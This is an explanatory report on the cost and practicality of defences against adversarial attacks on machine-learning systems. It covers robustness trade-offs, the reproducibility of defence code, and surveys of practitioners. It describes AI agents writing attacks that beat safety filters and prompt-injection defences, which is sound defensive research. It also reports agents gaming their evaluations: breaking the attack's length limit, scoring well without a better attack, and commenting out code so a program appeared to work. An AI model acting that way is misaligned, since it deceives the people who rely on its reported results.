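The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard. However, the 8.5-point figure may understate the loss, because Bunzel used the accuracy that ordinary models reached with their original training recipes, and later recipes give higher accuracy.

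These averages give a rough idea of when adversarial training is worthwhile. If attacks always fool the ordinary model, the robust model is 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images and 46.7 points more accurate on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is therefore better only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of the images. If an error on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. Few image services are likely to face attacks on 15% of their inputs, so adversarial training is usually worthwhile only if successful attacks are very harmful.

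### Paying again every month

A malware detector becomes less accurate as malware changes, so its developer has to retrain it regularly and repeat the adversarial training each time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* measured this burden over five monthly updates, using Windows malware from 2024. Each update combined a fixed set of older files with 500 recent ones.

The researchers tried two kinds of adversarial training. One used PGD, the step-by-step gradient attack described above, with five steps per batch. The other used MalGuise, which alters real malware without breaking it and finds useful alterations by trial and error. The table's last column gives the success rate of the attack used in training.

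| Training | Hours per update | Unaltered malware detected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.24 | 70.3% | PGD 100%, MalGuise 12.9% |
| PGD, small changes | 0.90 | 66.6% | 3.2% |
| PGD, changes four times as large | 0.90 | 57.5% | 12.1% |
| MalGuise, recent files only | 0.76 | 70.0% | 5.1% |
| MalGuise, recent and older files | 18.40 | 31.3% | 3.2% |

With PGD, training on larger changes took no more time but lowered detection by another nine points. Developers who trained only on small changes would avoid that loss, but the larger attack would then succeed 75.9% of the time. They therefore have to decide in advance how strong an attack to defend against.

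With MalGuise, attacking the older files as well as the recent ones lowered the attack success rate by only two more points and took 24 times as long. Generating altered versions of all the older malware accounted for 17.66 of the 18.40 hours. Detection of unaltered malware also fell sharply, probably because the altered files had replaced the ordinary older malware in the training data.

The version that lost the most accuracy would catch less malware than the undefended detector even if every malware author used MalGuise. In that case, out of 1,000 malicious programs, it would catch about 303, compared with about 612 for the undefended detector and 664 for the version trained on recent files. These are rough estimates because the researchers measured attack success only on malware that every version of the detector had caught before the attack.

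The lost detections matter far more than the computing time. The model was small, and an antivirus company can easily run one graphics card for 18 hours a month. The delay would be a bigger problem for a company that updates its detector daily or uses a much larger model.

Since training against one attack doesn't protect against the other, the researchers suggest running two detectors and blocking a file if either one flags it. They haven't tested this. If each detector had a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate could be as high as 2%.

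### How randomised smoothing works and what it costs

Randomised smoothing, the best-known certified defence, needs most of its extra computing when the model is in use. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard procedure:

1. The developer chooses a noise level, σ, and trains a classifier on images with that much random noise added.
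2. When a new image arrives, the system classifies 100 noisy copies of it and takes the most common label as its provisional answer.
3. The system classifies another 100,000 noisy copies and counts how many get the same label.
4. From this count it calculates *p*, a cautious estimate of how often the classifier gives that label to noisy copies. The true share is at least *p* with 99.9% confidence.
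5. If *p* is above one half, the system returns the label and guarantees that no change smaller than *R* can alter it. Otherwise it declines to answer.

The size of the change covered is

*R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 84%, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1 and *R* is about 0.5. If *p* is 99%, *R* is about 1.16.

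*R* measures the total change to an image. To calculate it, one squares the change to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adds up the squares and takes the square root. An *R* of 1 covers a change of 255 steps (the full range) in one pixel, 25 steps in each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps in each of 1,000. The ImageNet pictures had about 50,000 pixels, so an *R* of 1 would not cover a bold sticker or a cropped logo.

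More noise makes larger guarantees possible but also makes the picture harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report the following results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each size of change:

| Size of change covered (*R*) | Images classified correctly with the guarantee | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

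Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, a service with a million images a day would need about 1,270 cards running constantly. Newer cards are faster, but certifying an image still takes 100,100 runs of the model, or about 100,100 times as much computing as a single run. *RRISE* (2026) notes that this makes the method hard to deploy where response time matters.

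Using fewer copies limits the guarantee. Even if every copy gets the same label, *R* can be at most about 1.5σ with 100 copies, compared with 3.8σ with 100,000. An operator can skip the guarantee and take the most common label among 100 copies. This took 0.15 seconds per image in one test, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images, and an attacker could make it decline more often.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of the sampling in randomized smoothing with a direct calculation, which reduces the computation needed to certify an input by a factor of nearly ten. The method also doesn't need a classifier trained on noisy images, so developers avoid that extra training and the loss of accuracy it can cause.

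Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, go further by accepting a weaker guarantee. They start from a version of smoothing that runs the model 2,000 times per image and reduce this to 51 runs, 50 to choose the label and one to check whether to certify it. They tune the check beforehand on a sample of ordinary images so that, on average, it wrongly approves no more than a chosen share of inputs, which was 5% in their ImageNet test.

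This guarantee holds on average over many images, not for each one. An attacker who can choose which images to alter might therefore target those where the check fails. The test also covered very small changes, with an *R* of 0.14, or about one step in each of 1,000 pixels. At that size, the quick check certified 56% of images and full smoothing certified 70%. Sending the images that failed the quick check on to full smoothing raised the share to 72%, but took an average of 829 runs per image.

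Even 51 runs per input would be too many for most services built on large models, because each run already takes a lot of computing. A bank checking a few suspicious documents a day could run the model thousands of times on each one.

### What happens to a system's speed under attack

Some attackers want to overload a system rather than get a particular wrong answer. Against these attacks, the operator also has to consider how much useful work the system can still do with a defence in place. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AESOP*, using a traffic-monitoring system they built from publicly available models. The first model finds people and vehicles in an image, and the system sends each vehicle to a model that reads licence plates and needs much more computation.

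The attackers slightly altered images so that the first model reported hundreds of vehicles that weren't there. Ten attacked images produced 9,315 requests to the licence-plate model, compared with six for ten ordinary images. The system slowed from 0.578 images per second to 0.006, about one image every three minutes.

Li and colleagues first tried ignoring low-confidence detections and processing the rest in batches. Together, these raised the speed to only 0.018 images per second, because the attack produces false detections with high confidence.

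Queue limits, which discard new detections when the queue is full, restored 50% to 69% of normal speed by discarding about 96% of detections. An operator watching only the speed might not notice the loss. Li and colleagues warn that the system could miss the same share of real vehicles during an attack. The limits discarded nothing when every image was ordinary, but the researchers did not test them on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, so the share of real vehicles missed could be quite different from 96%.

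They also tested three defences on mixtures of ordinary and attacked images: adding random noise, lightly blurring each image, and removing images that a separate classifier flagged as attacks. The table gives average speeds in images per second.

| Share of images attacked | No defence | Random noise | Blurring | Attack filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.662 | 0.648 | 0.633 | 0.664 |
| 1% | 0.319 | 0.579 | 0.523 | 0.523 |
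| 5% | 0.071 | 0.337 | 0.356 | 0.292 |
| 10% | 0.037 | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.175 |

With no attack, each defence slowed the system by less than 5%. With no defence, a single attacked image in 100 halved its speed.

The filter's averages are misleading. When one image in 100 was hostile, the filter caught it in three of five trials and the system ran normally. In the other two, it missed the image and the speed fell to 0.30. When ten images were hostile, it caught eight, but the two it missed created so much work that the system ran at about a quarter of normal speed. Detecting 80% of attacks is therefore of limited use when one missed attack can cause this much delay.

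Li and colleagues suggest limiting how much work the system may send to each model, which would address the problem more directly, but they didn't test this. They had full control of their system and do not claim that anyone has deployed it. They tested at most 100 images at a time, so the exact speeds are weak evidence of how fast a commercial product would run.

### Who pays, and when is a small loss too much?

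The company running a system pays for training, extra model runs and the staff who check alarms, while its users bear the lost accuracy and false alarms. The company can save money in ways that leave users worse off, for instance by blocking every flagged input automatically instead of having someone review it. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user can sometimes get an answer by rephrasing it, but Shire and Kim point out that a prompt blocked by a detector never reaches the model.

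False alarms are also more common for some users than others, as they were for older people in Homeland Security's face tests. To find out which users are most affected, a company has to measure the false alarm rate separately for the groups most likely to set off its detector.

Leaving a model undefended can also harm its users. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports tests in which altered pictures made commercial image-interpreting AI models misidentify people or let banned content through. The attacks used basic techniques known for over a decade and succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models. Someone who asks a model about an altered picture sees nothing unusual and may act on a wrong answer. The developer may have no practical remedy, because adversarial training scales poorly to models of this size.

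Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a two-point loss of accuracy as an insurance premium, while a ten-point loss might make a model unusable. But even two points can be too much if attacks are rare. In the service with a million inputs and 100 attacks a day, a two-point loss means 20,000 more errors a day to stop at most 100 attacks. The defence is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 200 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A bank might decide that it does if the attack empties an account and the ordinary error means a customer has to take another selfie. The difference in harm is much less likely to be that large when ordinary errors are themselves dangerous, for example if a car misses a stop sign.

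The same reasoning applies to false alarms. The detector in the first example stops one attack for every 105 false alarms at a false positive rate of 1%, and one for every five at 0.05%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests that more false alarms may be justified when the response is to phone a customer back before a large transfer than when it is to block routine calls. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. In its worked example, a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. If attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of the calls it checks, its precision (the share of flagged calls that are attacks) rises from 8.3% to 47.6%.

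## Can an ordinary engineering team install and check these defences?

A team can install a defence fairly easily if it comes as a maintained library, a filter or a safeguard built into a hosted model. Defences published as research code are harder to install, because much of that code no longer runs without repairs. Checking a defence takes more skill than installing it, since ready-made attacks on their default settings can make a weak defence look strong. AI agents have begun to write better attacks, which may let more teams test defences seriously. Someone still has to design a fair test and notice if the agent breaks its rules.

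### How much of the published code still runs?

A team first has to choose a defence, and the literature makes this difficult. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, an overview from the Dutch research organisation TNO, counted 5,415 papers on adversarial machine learning in cybersecurity from 2023 alone. They complain that researchers often present small changes to existing methods as breakthroughs and use inconsistent terminology. They sorted the defences by the stage of a model's life at which each applies, but did not test whether they work in practice.

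Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, tried to get a sample of published tools running. The team, at Purdue University, surveyed 35 tools from the previous 12 years. Some defend against evasion or poisoning, while others protect privacy, reduce bias, explain a model's decisions or prove who owns it. The results were as follows:

- 11 tools had no public code.
- 4 worked only on tables of data, and the team was testing image classifiers.
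- 6 had bugs that the team could not repair.
- 14 ran and came within 3% of their published results.

Some of the 14 ran unchanged. The others needed small repairs, such as a newer version of Python or replacements for functions that a library no longer included.

A tool that runs on its own may still not fit into a product. One tool produced a list of zeros and ones marking suspicious training examples, so Sharma and colleagues had to add a step that removed those examples before training. Other tools worked only with a particular training procedure, so a team using a different one could not simply add them. The researchers put each tool they used in a container, a package that holds the software versions a program needs, so that tools with incompatible requirements could work in the same system, which they call Landseer. They eventually brought 11 tools into it.

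Larger studies had less success. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a check by Olszewski and colleagues, who spent over eight person-years on 744 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences. Of these papers, 298 came with code or other materials. The researchers got 46% of these packages to run, and only 20% of those they tested gave the published results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found 211 varied papers on defences against adversarial images, all with public code. After a few hours on each, they could reproduce 46, or 22%.

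Sharma and colleagues compare their success rate of about 40% with Olszewski and colleagues' 20%. But the 40% is a share of all 35 tools, including those without code, while the 20% appears to be a share of only the code that was tested. Measured that way, Sharma and colleagues' rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Their willingness to make repairs probably also raised the rate.

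Carlini and colleagues often could not run a defence's code because they could not install the right versions of old libraries, or because the developers had not explained how to train the model. These failures don't show that the defence doesn't work, but a team that can't run the code still has to rewrite the defence or pick another.

### What happens when a team combines defences?

A product may need several defences at once, and they can interfere with one another. Sharma and colleagues tested more than 700 combinations of their tools on a small model that classifies small colour photographs. They counted two tools as conflicting if using both made at least one measure worse by more than 2%, and treated smaller changes as noise.

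They compared their results with earlier work on 15 pairs of tools and found that the tools conflicted in eight. Adversarial training conflicted with all five of the tools paired with it. One of these was watermarking, which teaches a model to give a chosen answer to specially marked inputs so that its owner can later identify a stolen copy. The watermark works much like a backdoor, and adversarial training tends to erase it.

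Timing also affected how well the defences worked together. Adversarial training conflicted with a tool that removes backdoors from a finished model. But when the researchers removed suspicious examples before training instead, both the cleaning and the adversarial training improved by more than 5% on their own measures. With adversarial training in use, cleaning the data before adding the watermark gave better results than cleaning it afterwards. Without a third defence, the order made no difference.

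An engineer could not easily have worked this out in advance. Duddu and colleagues had devised a way to predict conflicts without running experiments, and it predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would work together, but their own experiments then showed a conflict. A team therefore has to test the combination it plans to use. Ten optional defences give 1,024 combinations, even without counting different orders. Landseer reduces the computing by reusing steps that combinations share. The conflicts found with Landseer may not occur in larger models or with other kinds of data.

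### Two open toolkits

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library that began at IBM, saves a team from having to assemble research code. It provides attacks, defences and robustness measures for evasion and poisoning, and also covers attempts to copy a model or learn about its training data. It works with most popular machine learning frameworks and with images, tables, audio and video.

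ART's users have to define the threat model themselves by deciding what the attacker knows, which parts of the input the attacker can change and by how much. They then choose an attack and its settings. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that all 31 evasion defences listed in ART either filter inputs or change the model. A team that chose only from that list would miss query caps, account bans and restricted permissions.

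The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists ART as active but rates its health as "Fair", partly because development is slow. Three active maintainers can approve changes, and the median response time is 30 days. The latest version dates from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, which counted about 27,700 downloads in 30 days. That count includes repeated installs by automated systems, so the number of users is unclear.

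Version 1.20.0 of ART dropped support for two older frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet (NewReleases, *ART 1.20.0*), which makes older defences harder to check. Of the 51 defence implementations that Carlini and colleagues got running, 16 use TensorFlow 1. To test one of these with ART, a team would have to use an old version of the library or rewrite the defence.

Software used for testing can also be a security risk. *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1, the latest version listed on pepy.tech. The flaw affects ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs. When the component loads a malicious model file for a robustness test, the file can run its own code. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that research code may also carry hidden risks into real systems. A team should therefore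 test unfamiliar models and defences on an isolated machine.

Dioptra, from NIST, is mainly a tool for organising tests. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* describes it as software for assessing, analysing and tracking the risks of AI systems. According to NCCoE, the NIST cybersecurity centre that built it, researchers can easily swap in different datasets, models, attacks, defences and evaluation methods. This should help a company run the same test on each new version of a model. The company still has to choose suitable components and decide what result is good enough.

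NIST intended Dioptra partly for small and medium-sized businesses, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*) that Dioptra's open development began in 2022 and that it left its early test phase in July 2024. NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the project's status as "Preparing Draft", so NIST has not finished it.

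Download counts and feature lists don't show whether engineers use tools such as ART or Dioptra correctly. A direct test would be to give engineers with no security training a model with a weak defence, and count how many find the weakness within a day using one of these tools.

### Filters and hosted models

Teams that build on language models can put a ready-made filter in front of the model. One example is GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reads a safety policy and a message, then classifies the message as safe or unsafe (*Claudini*, 2026). The team writes the policy, so it can adapt the filter to its product without training a model. The team then has to measure how often its policy blocks harmless messages. Because anyone can download the filter, attackers can develop attacks on their own copy, as they could with the public version of Magika.

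Cloud companies also run filters as a service, such as Google's Model Armor. The customer has nothing to maintain but cannot inspect the model, which rules out white-box tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke Model Armor, among other defences, so a customer cannot assume that a large supplier has solved the problem.

Safeguards built into a hosted model need no installation, so the team mainly chooses which model to use and what permissions to give it. Testing these safeguards is difficult because well-known attacks rarely succeed on recent models. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports success rates of 0% to 5% for three standard injection templates on GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that its researchers wrote by hand for the test scenarios succeeded 2.1% to 5.6% of the time.

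*AgentDyn* concludes that attacks lag behind defences. That seems too optimistic, because the search attack by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had already beaten GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios on another benchmark. A team therefore can't use the standard templates to tell whether a filter added to one of these models does anything.

### Why a default test can give false confidence

When a team tests an image classifier, a wrong setting can make an attack fail whether or not the defence works. Suppose the team lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.3, a standard limit for pictures of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the team's images use values from 0 to 255, a change of 0.3 is only about a thousandth of the range. The attack will nearly always fail, and the model will appear highly robust.

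Too few steps can have a similar effect. In the step-by-step attack described in the last section, an attacker who starts from the original image and takes *k* steps of size α can change a pixel value by at most

*k × α*

If an attacker may change each value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a test attack with five steps of size 1 can change it by only 5. That leaves over a third of the attacker's allowance unused.

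Even when an attack's default settings are valid, they may be far from the best. *Claudini* reports that using a standard program to tune the strongest of 33 existing attacks on a small language model cut the attack's error from 4.02 to 2.45 on targets not used for tuning. The error measures how far the model is from giving the output the attacker wants. An engineer who runs the attack without tuning it therefore tests against a noticeably weaker attacker.

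The strength of an adaptive test also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In one setting, *APEX* (2026) used an attack that proposed one new injection per round for at most four rounds, whereas Nasr, Carlini and colleagues allowed hundreds of queries. *RATION* (2026) tuned attacks against its own defence but not against the others in its comparison, and acknowledges that its figures may understate how vulnerable the others are. A team comparing two defences has to tune a separate attack for each.

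A proper check involves at least the following steps:

1. Write down who might attack, what they can see and change, and how many attempts they can make.
2. Run the defence on its original data and confirm the published figures.
3. Switch the defence off and confirm that the attack works on the unprotected model.
4. Attack the whole system with the defence on, revising the attack when it fails, and keep increasing the budget until the success rate stops rising.
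5. Measure false alarms on the product's own harmless inputs, with the threshold the product will use.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the model or the defence changes.

Most engineers could do steps 2, 3 and 5 by following good instructions. Step 5 needs more data than teams may expect, because being 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms among them. Teams often can't take this rate from a paper, because most published evaluations of agent defences omit it, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

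Step 4 needs a specialist's judgement. Carlini and colleagues break the work into stages for an image classifier. The tester first gets the defended model to process images correctly, then rewrites it so that a program can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. Next, the tester uses that calculation to make one small change to an image that should increase the model's error. If the error doesn't increase, the calculation may be misleading, and the tester has to fix it before running the full attack.

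### Can AI agents do the work?

Heye and colleagues gave an agent research papers and their code to install. The agent typed commands, read the error messages and tried again. Human researchers had managed to run 82 packages from a set of 311 papers by following the instructions. The agent set up 23 of those 82, or 28%.

The agent also reported success on 46 packages that the human researchers had not got running. Some of these may have been real repairs and others mistakes. During development, the agent had made one program "work" by turning all its code into comments, so that it did nothing. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably do much better. Engineers would still need to check that the installed defence reproduces the published results.

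Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can attack 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 use real research code and 24 are tidy versions written for a course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a set limit so that the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

The best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and beat 11 of the 51 defences. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on real code but beat 18 of the 24 course versions, which suggests that untidy code caused much of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could work with, and could calculate the effect of each pixel in 22. No model beat any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks.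 These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

*Claudini*, from researchers in Germany and Britain, had newer agents write programs that generate attacks, rather than write individual attacks. The agents started with 33 published attack programs and a script that scored each new program using a fixed amount of computing. An agent read the earlier results, wrote a new version and ran it, repeating this for about 100 rounds.

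| Target | Best existing attack | Best attack written by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction | 47.5% | 80% |
| MetaSecAlign (70 billion parameters), 50 prompt injections | 82% | 100% |

In these tests, the researchers used requests and injections that the agents had not worked on. For the MetaSecAlign test, the agents had developed their programs only on three unrelated models, with random target text. A request that fools the safeguard model would get past the filter, but the model behind it might still refuse.

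The agents had few new ideas. They made most of their progress by combining published methods and tuning the settings, work that default tests leave out. They also depended on the collection of earlier attacks. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one published attack and internet access, its best error was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive testing. These results weaken that conclusion, at least for defences where a clear numerical score can guide an agent's attack. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive such agents. This is a reasonable minimum, and it would give a team level 2 evidence without the need to hire an attack specialist.

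The method needs access to the model's parameters, so a team can't use it on a model it rents. Other researchers are automating attacks on complete systems. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), for example, describes an automated search for vulnerabilities in production agents.

Agents can also exploit the scoring. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude started breaking the limit on the attack's length and reusing its previous best answers as starting points. Its score improved greatly, but its attacks did no better on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a way to score well without producing a better attack program. A team that uses an agent this way should keep some test cases hidden from it and have an engineer read the winning program before trusting the result.

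## Do organisations have the expertise to deploy them?

Most of the organisations that researchers have studied lacked the expertise to deploy these defences, although the most detailed evidence is more than three years old. In interviews and surveys published between 2020 and 2023, few practitioners knew much about attacks on machine learning, and hardly any had installed a defence designed to counter them. Larger surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that more organisations now review the security of their AI tools, but the headline figures do not show whether anyone has tested the defences by attacking the systems.

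### Early interviews at large organisations and start-ups

In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important to their business, but only five reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, apparently by adding three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer.

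These organisations should have been better prepared than most, because the majority worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking. All had fairly mature machine learning projects, and none was a start-up. Even so, many of their security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch came with protection against attacks, because they expected large companies to have tested their own software. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms.

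Kumar and colleagues also asked respondents which attack would harm their organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, in which an outsider copies a model by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. Only two chose adversarial examples, although most academic work at the time was about evasion. A company worried mainly about poisoning or model stealing would therefore have found less research to help it.

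Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. They asked participants to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Two multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments. The paper dates the interviews to 2019, but that is probably wrong, because it also says the pandemic forced the team to hold them online. Most participants had a PhD and had taken courses in machine learning.

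Despite this training, many participants confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary break-ins. When the interviewers brought up backdoors, one participant thought of a malicious Python module. Another started to discuss evasion and ended up talking about the keys that protect the company's systems. The confusion matters because passwords and encryption do not stop an attacker who has permission to send inputs to the model.

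Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defence such as encryption, and the other two mentioned no defence at all. Eight also mentioned something that makes attacks on machine learning harder, but they had often introduced it for another reason. Three had people checking the model's work, but not as protection against attackers. These companies could remove a useful defence without realising it, as could the carmakers whose sign readers happen to store signs in memory.

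Seven participants doubted attackers had the motive or ability, and four thought somebody else was responsible. One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning. Attacks like these don't require much technical skill, so the lack of sophisticated attackers is only slightly reassuring.

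Bieringer and colleagues also noticed participants rarely described a single model. Six of the 15 had several uses of machine learning in one project or several separate processes, and one said the company's models were "chained one after the other". Researchers usually design and test a defence for one model. To use it in such a system, a company needs someone who understands how the parts work together.

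### Why had so few practitioners installed a defence?

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked for the reasons by interviewing 21 people, mostly data scientists and engineers, for an average of 80 minutes. They recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid each one $89. The job advertisement did not mention security, to avoid favouring applicants with an interest in it. Participants had one to 14 years of experience and lived on five continents. Their work included forecasting sales, valuing property, transcribing calls and analysing military data.

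Mink and colleagues let interview participants describe their work before raising security, and explained attacks on machine learning only near the end. Nearly half had not known about such attacks. Only one had ever implemented a defence, only one had tested a model for weaknesses to attack before releasing it, and none monitored their models for attacks. The researchers trace this to three groups of barriers: staff don't learn about the attacks, they can't judge the risk to their own systems, and their companies make defences hard to implement.

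Some participants had never come across the subject because they thought security had little to do with machine learning. One considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Many understood that training data might leak but were not similarly concerned about a trained model.

Participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which rarely included attacks on machine learning. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Some participants had earned specialised certificates because clients or government agencies demanded them, but none covered machine learning, and Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that did. Only one participant, a defence contractor, had worked on a task that required protection against these attacks, and the contractor's team still had to persuade its data suppliers that the danger was real.

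Three participants had come across the subject at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had heard about attacks by chance, in podcasts or on social media, and one remarked that the podcasts covered the hackers more than the models. Research papers were more detailed, but participants found them slow to read and hard to apply. Most people ask a colleague when they get stuck, but only the defence contractor had colleagues who were experts in both security and machine learning.

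Even participants who knew about the attacks could misjudge their exposure. One believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, but customers could query its models over the internet, and a black-box attacker only needs to send inputs. Another, who worked with sensitive financial data, trusted their company's security team to stop any attack before it reached the model. A dishonest client with permission to query the model might extract some of that data without breaking in.

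The companies' routine tests were unlikely to correct such mistakes. Participants mostly measured accuracy on ordinary data. Some also tried odd inputs by hand, and one offered colleagues "a treat if you can break the model". Testing by hand can expose careless errors but will probably miss inputs optimised by an attacker. After release, some participants watched for changes in the data or waited for clients to complain. They could easily have missed a few evasion attacks or an untriggered backdoor, so such a company can't treat the absence of known incidents as evidence that it is safe.

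Company structure made defences harder to implement. Machine learning and security staff rarely worked together, and one participant described them as living in "two different sets of worlds". Engineers who collected data often didn't know how others would use it, and data scientists often didn't know how their colleagues had gathered it. This separation makes backdoors especially hard to handle, because the poison enters with the data and does harm only once the model is in use.

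In most cases nobody had the job of protecting the model. Participants variously thought the job belonged to security staff, IT staff, web developers or the owner of the company, and only one knew of a dedicated team. A few had taken precautions on their own initiative. One had removed private information from a dataset, but a company can't rely on every employee to do that.

Defences also had to compete with other work for time and money. One participant had such short deadlines that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The defence contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Defence contractors face unusually determined attackers, so a retailer that forecasts sales would presumably need much less. Participants also disagreed about whether it was acceptable to lose accuracy in exchange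 for protection. One thought a bank would refuse to give up any, while another thought customers would accept a loss if an attack could wreck the whole project.

When Mink and colleagues asked participants how they would install a defence, many said they would look for a ready-made package or a feature of their cloud platform, but none knew of one. Yet Kumar and colleagues had listed several testing tools in 2020, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which also contains defences. The immediate obstacle for these participants was finding out that tools existed. They would then have met the difficulties described in the last section. One participant had already found that reproducing a paper's results "is never straightforward".

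The figure of 20 in 21 without a defence is not an estimate for the whole industry. Mink and colleagues set out to identify barriers, not measure how common they are, and they warn against generalising. Freelancers may also know less than permanent staff about a client's security, so some clients may have had protections the participants never saw. Several participants built internal forecasting systems that outsiders had little chance to attack, and a company may reasonably leave such a system without a specialised defence. The explanations deserve more weight than the count, because Kumar's and Bieringer's teams found similar misunderstandings, and a similar tendency to leave the problem to others, in very different organisations.

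### What larger surveys of practitioners add

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people anonymously. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 35% of security and 29% of attacks on machine learning, but only 17% reported knowledge of all three. These figures may be too high, because the researchers recruited partly through online groups for practitioners, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Some of the people they contacted also declined because they felt they knew too little.

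The researchers also tested how reliable the answers were by including a made-up attack, in which altered training data would delete a model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks on average, but some still reported high concern. Ratings of concern are therefore a rough guide at best to what people understand.

Twenty-four respondents (17%) said that someone or something had got round their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described an evasion or poisoning attack. Two of those cases involved errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In a third, job seekers had flooded a system to improve their chances. In a fourth, workers who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. A company could probably do more about that problem by checking labels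 and talking to its staff than by installing software.

Respondents who knew about attacks on machine learning reported more protective measures than those who did not, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This fits the idea that expertise leads to better protection, but a company that has suffered an attack may also both install defences and teach its staff about attacks. Grosse and colleagues found more measures in organisations that had experienced incidents. They also counted documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response as measures, so a company reporting more measures did not necessarily have a defence built for machine learning. Organisation size made no significant difference.

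A year later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do to their systems. The answers show which attacks a company's experts would actually have to deal with:

| What outsiders could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Send inputs and see the outputs | 32.8% |
| Send inputs without seeing the outputs | 7.4% |
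| Access the training data | 6.6% |
| Access the model's parameters | 7.7% |
| None of these | 25.1% |

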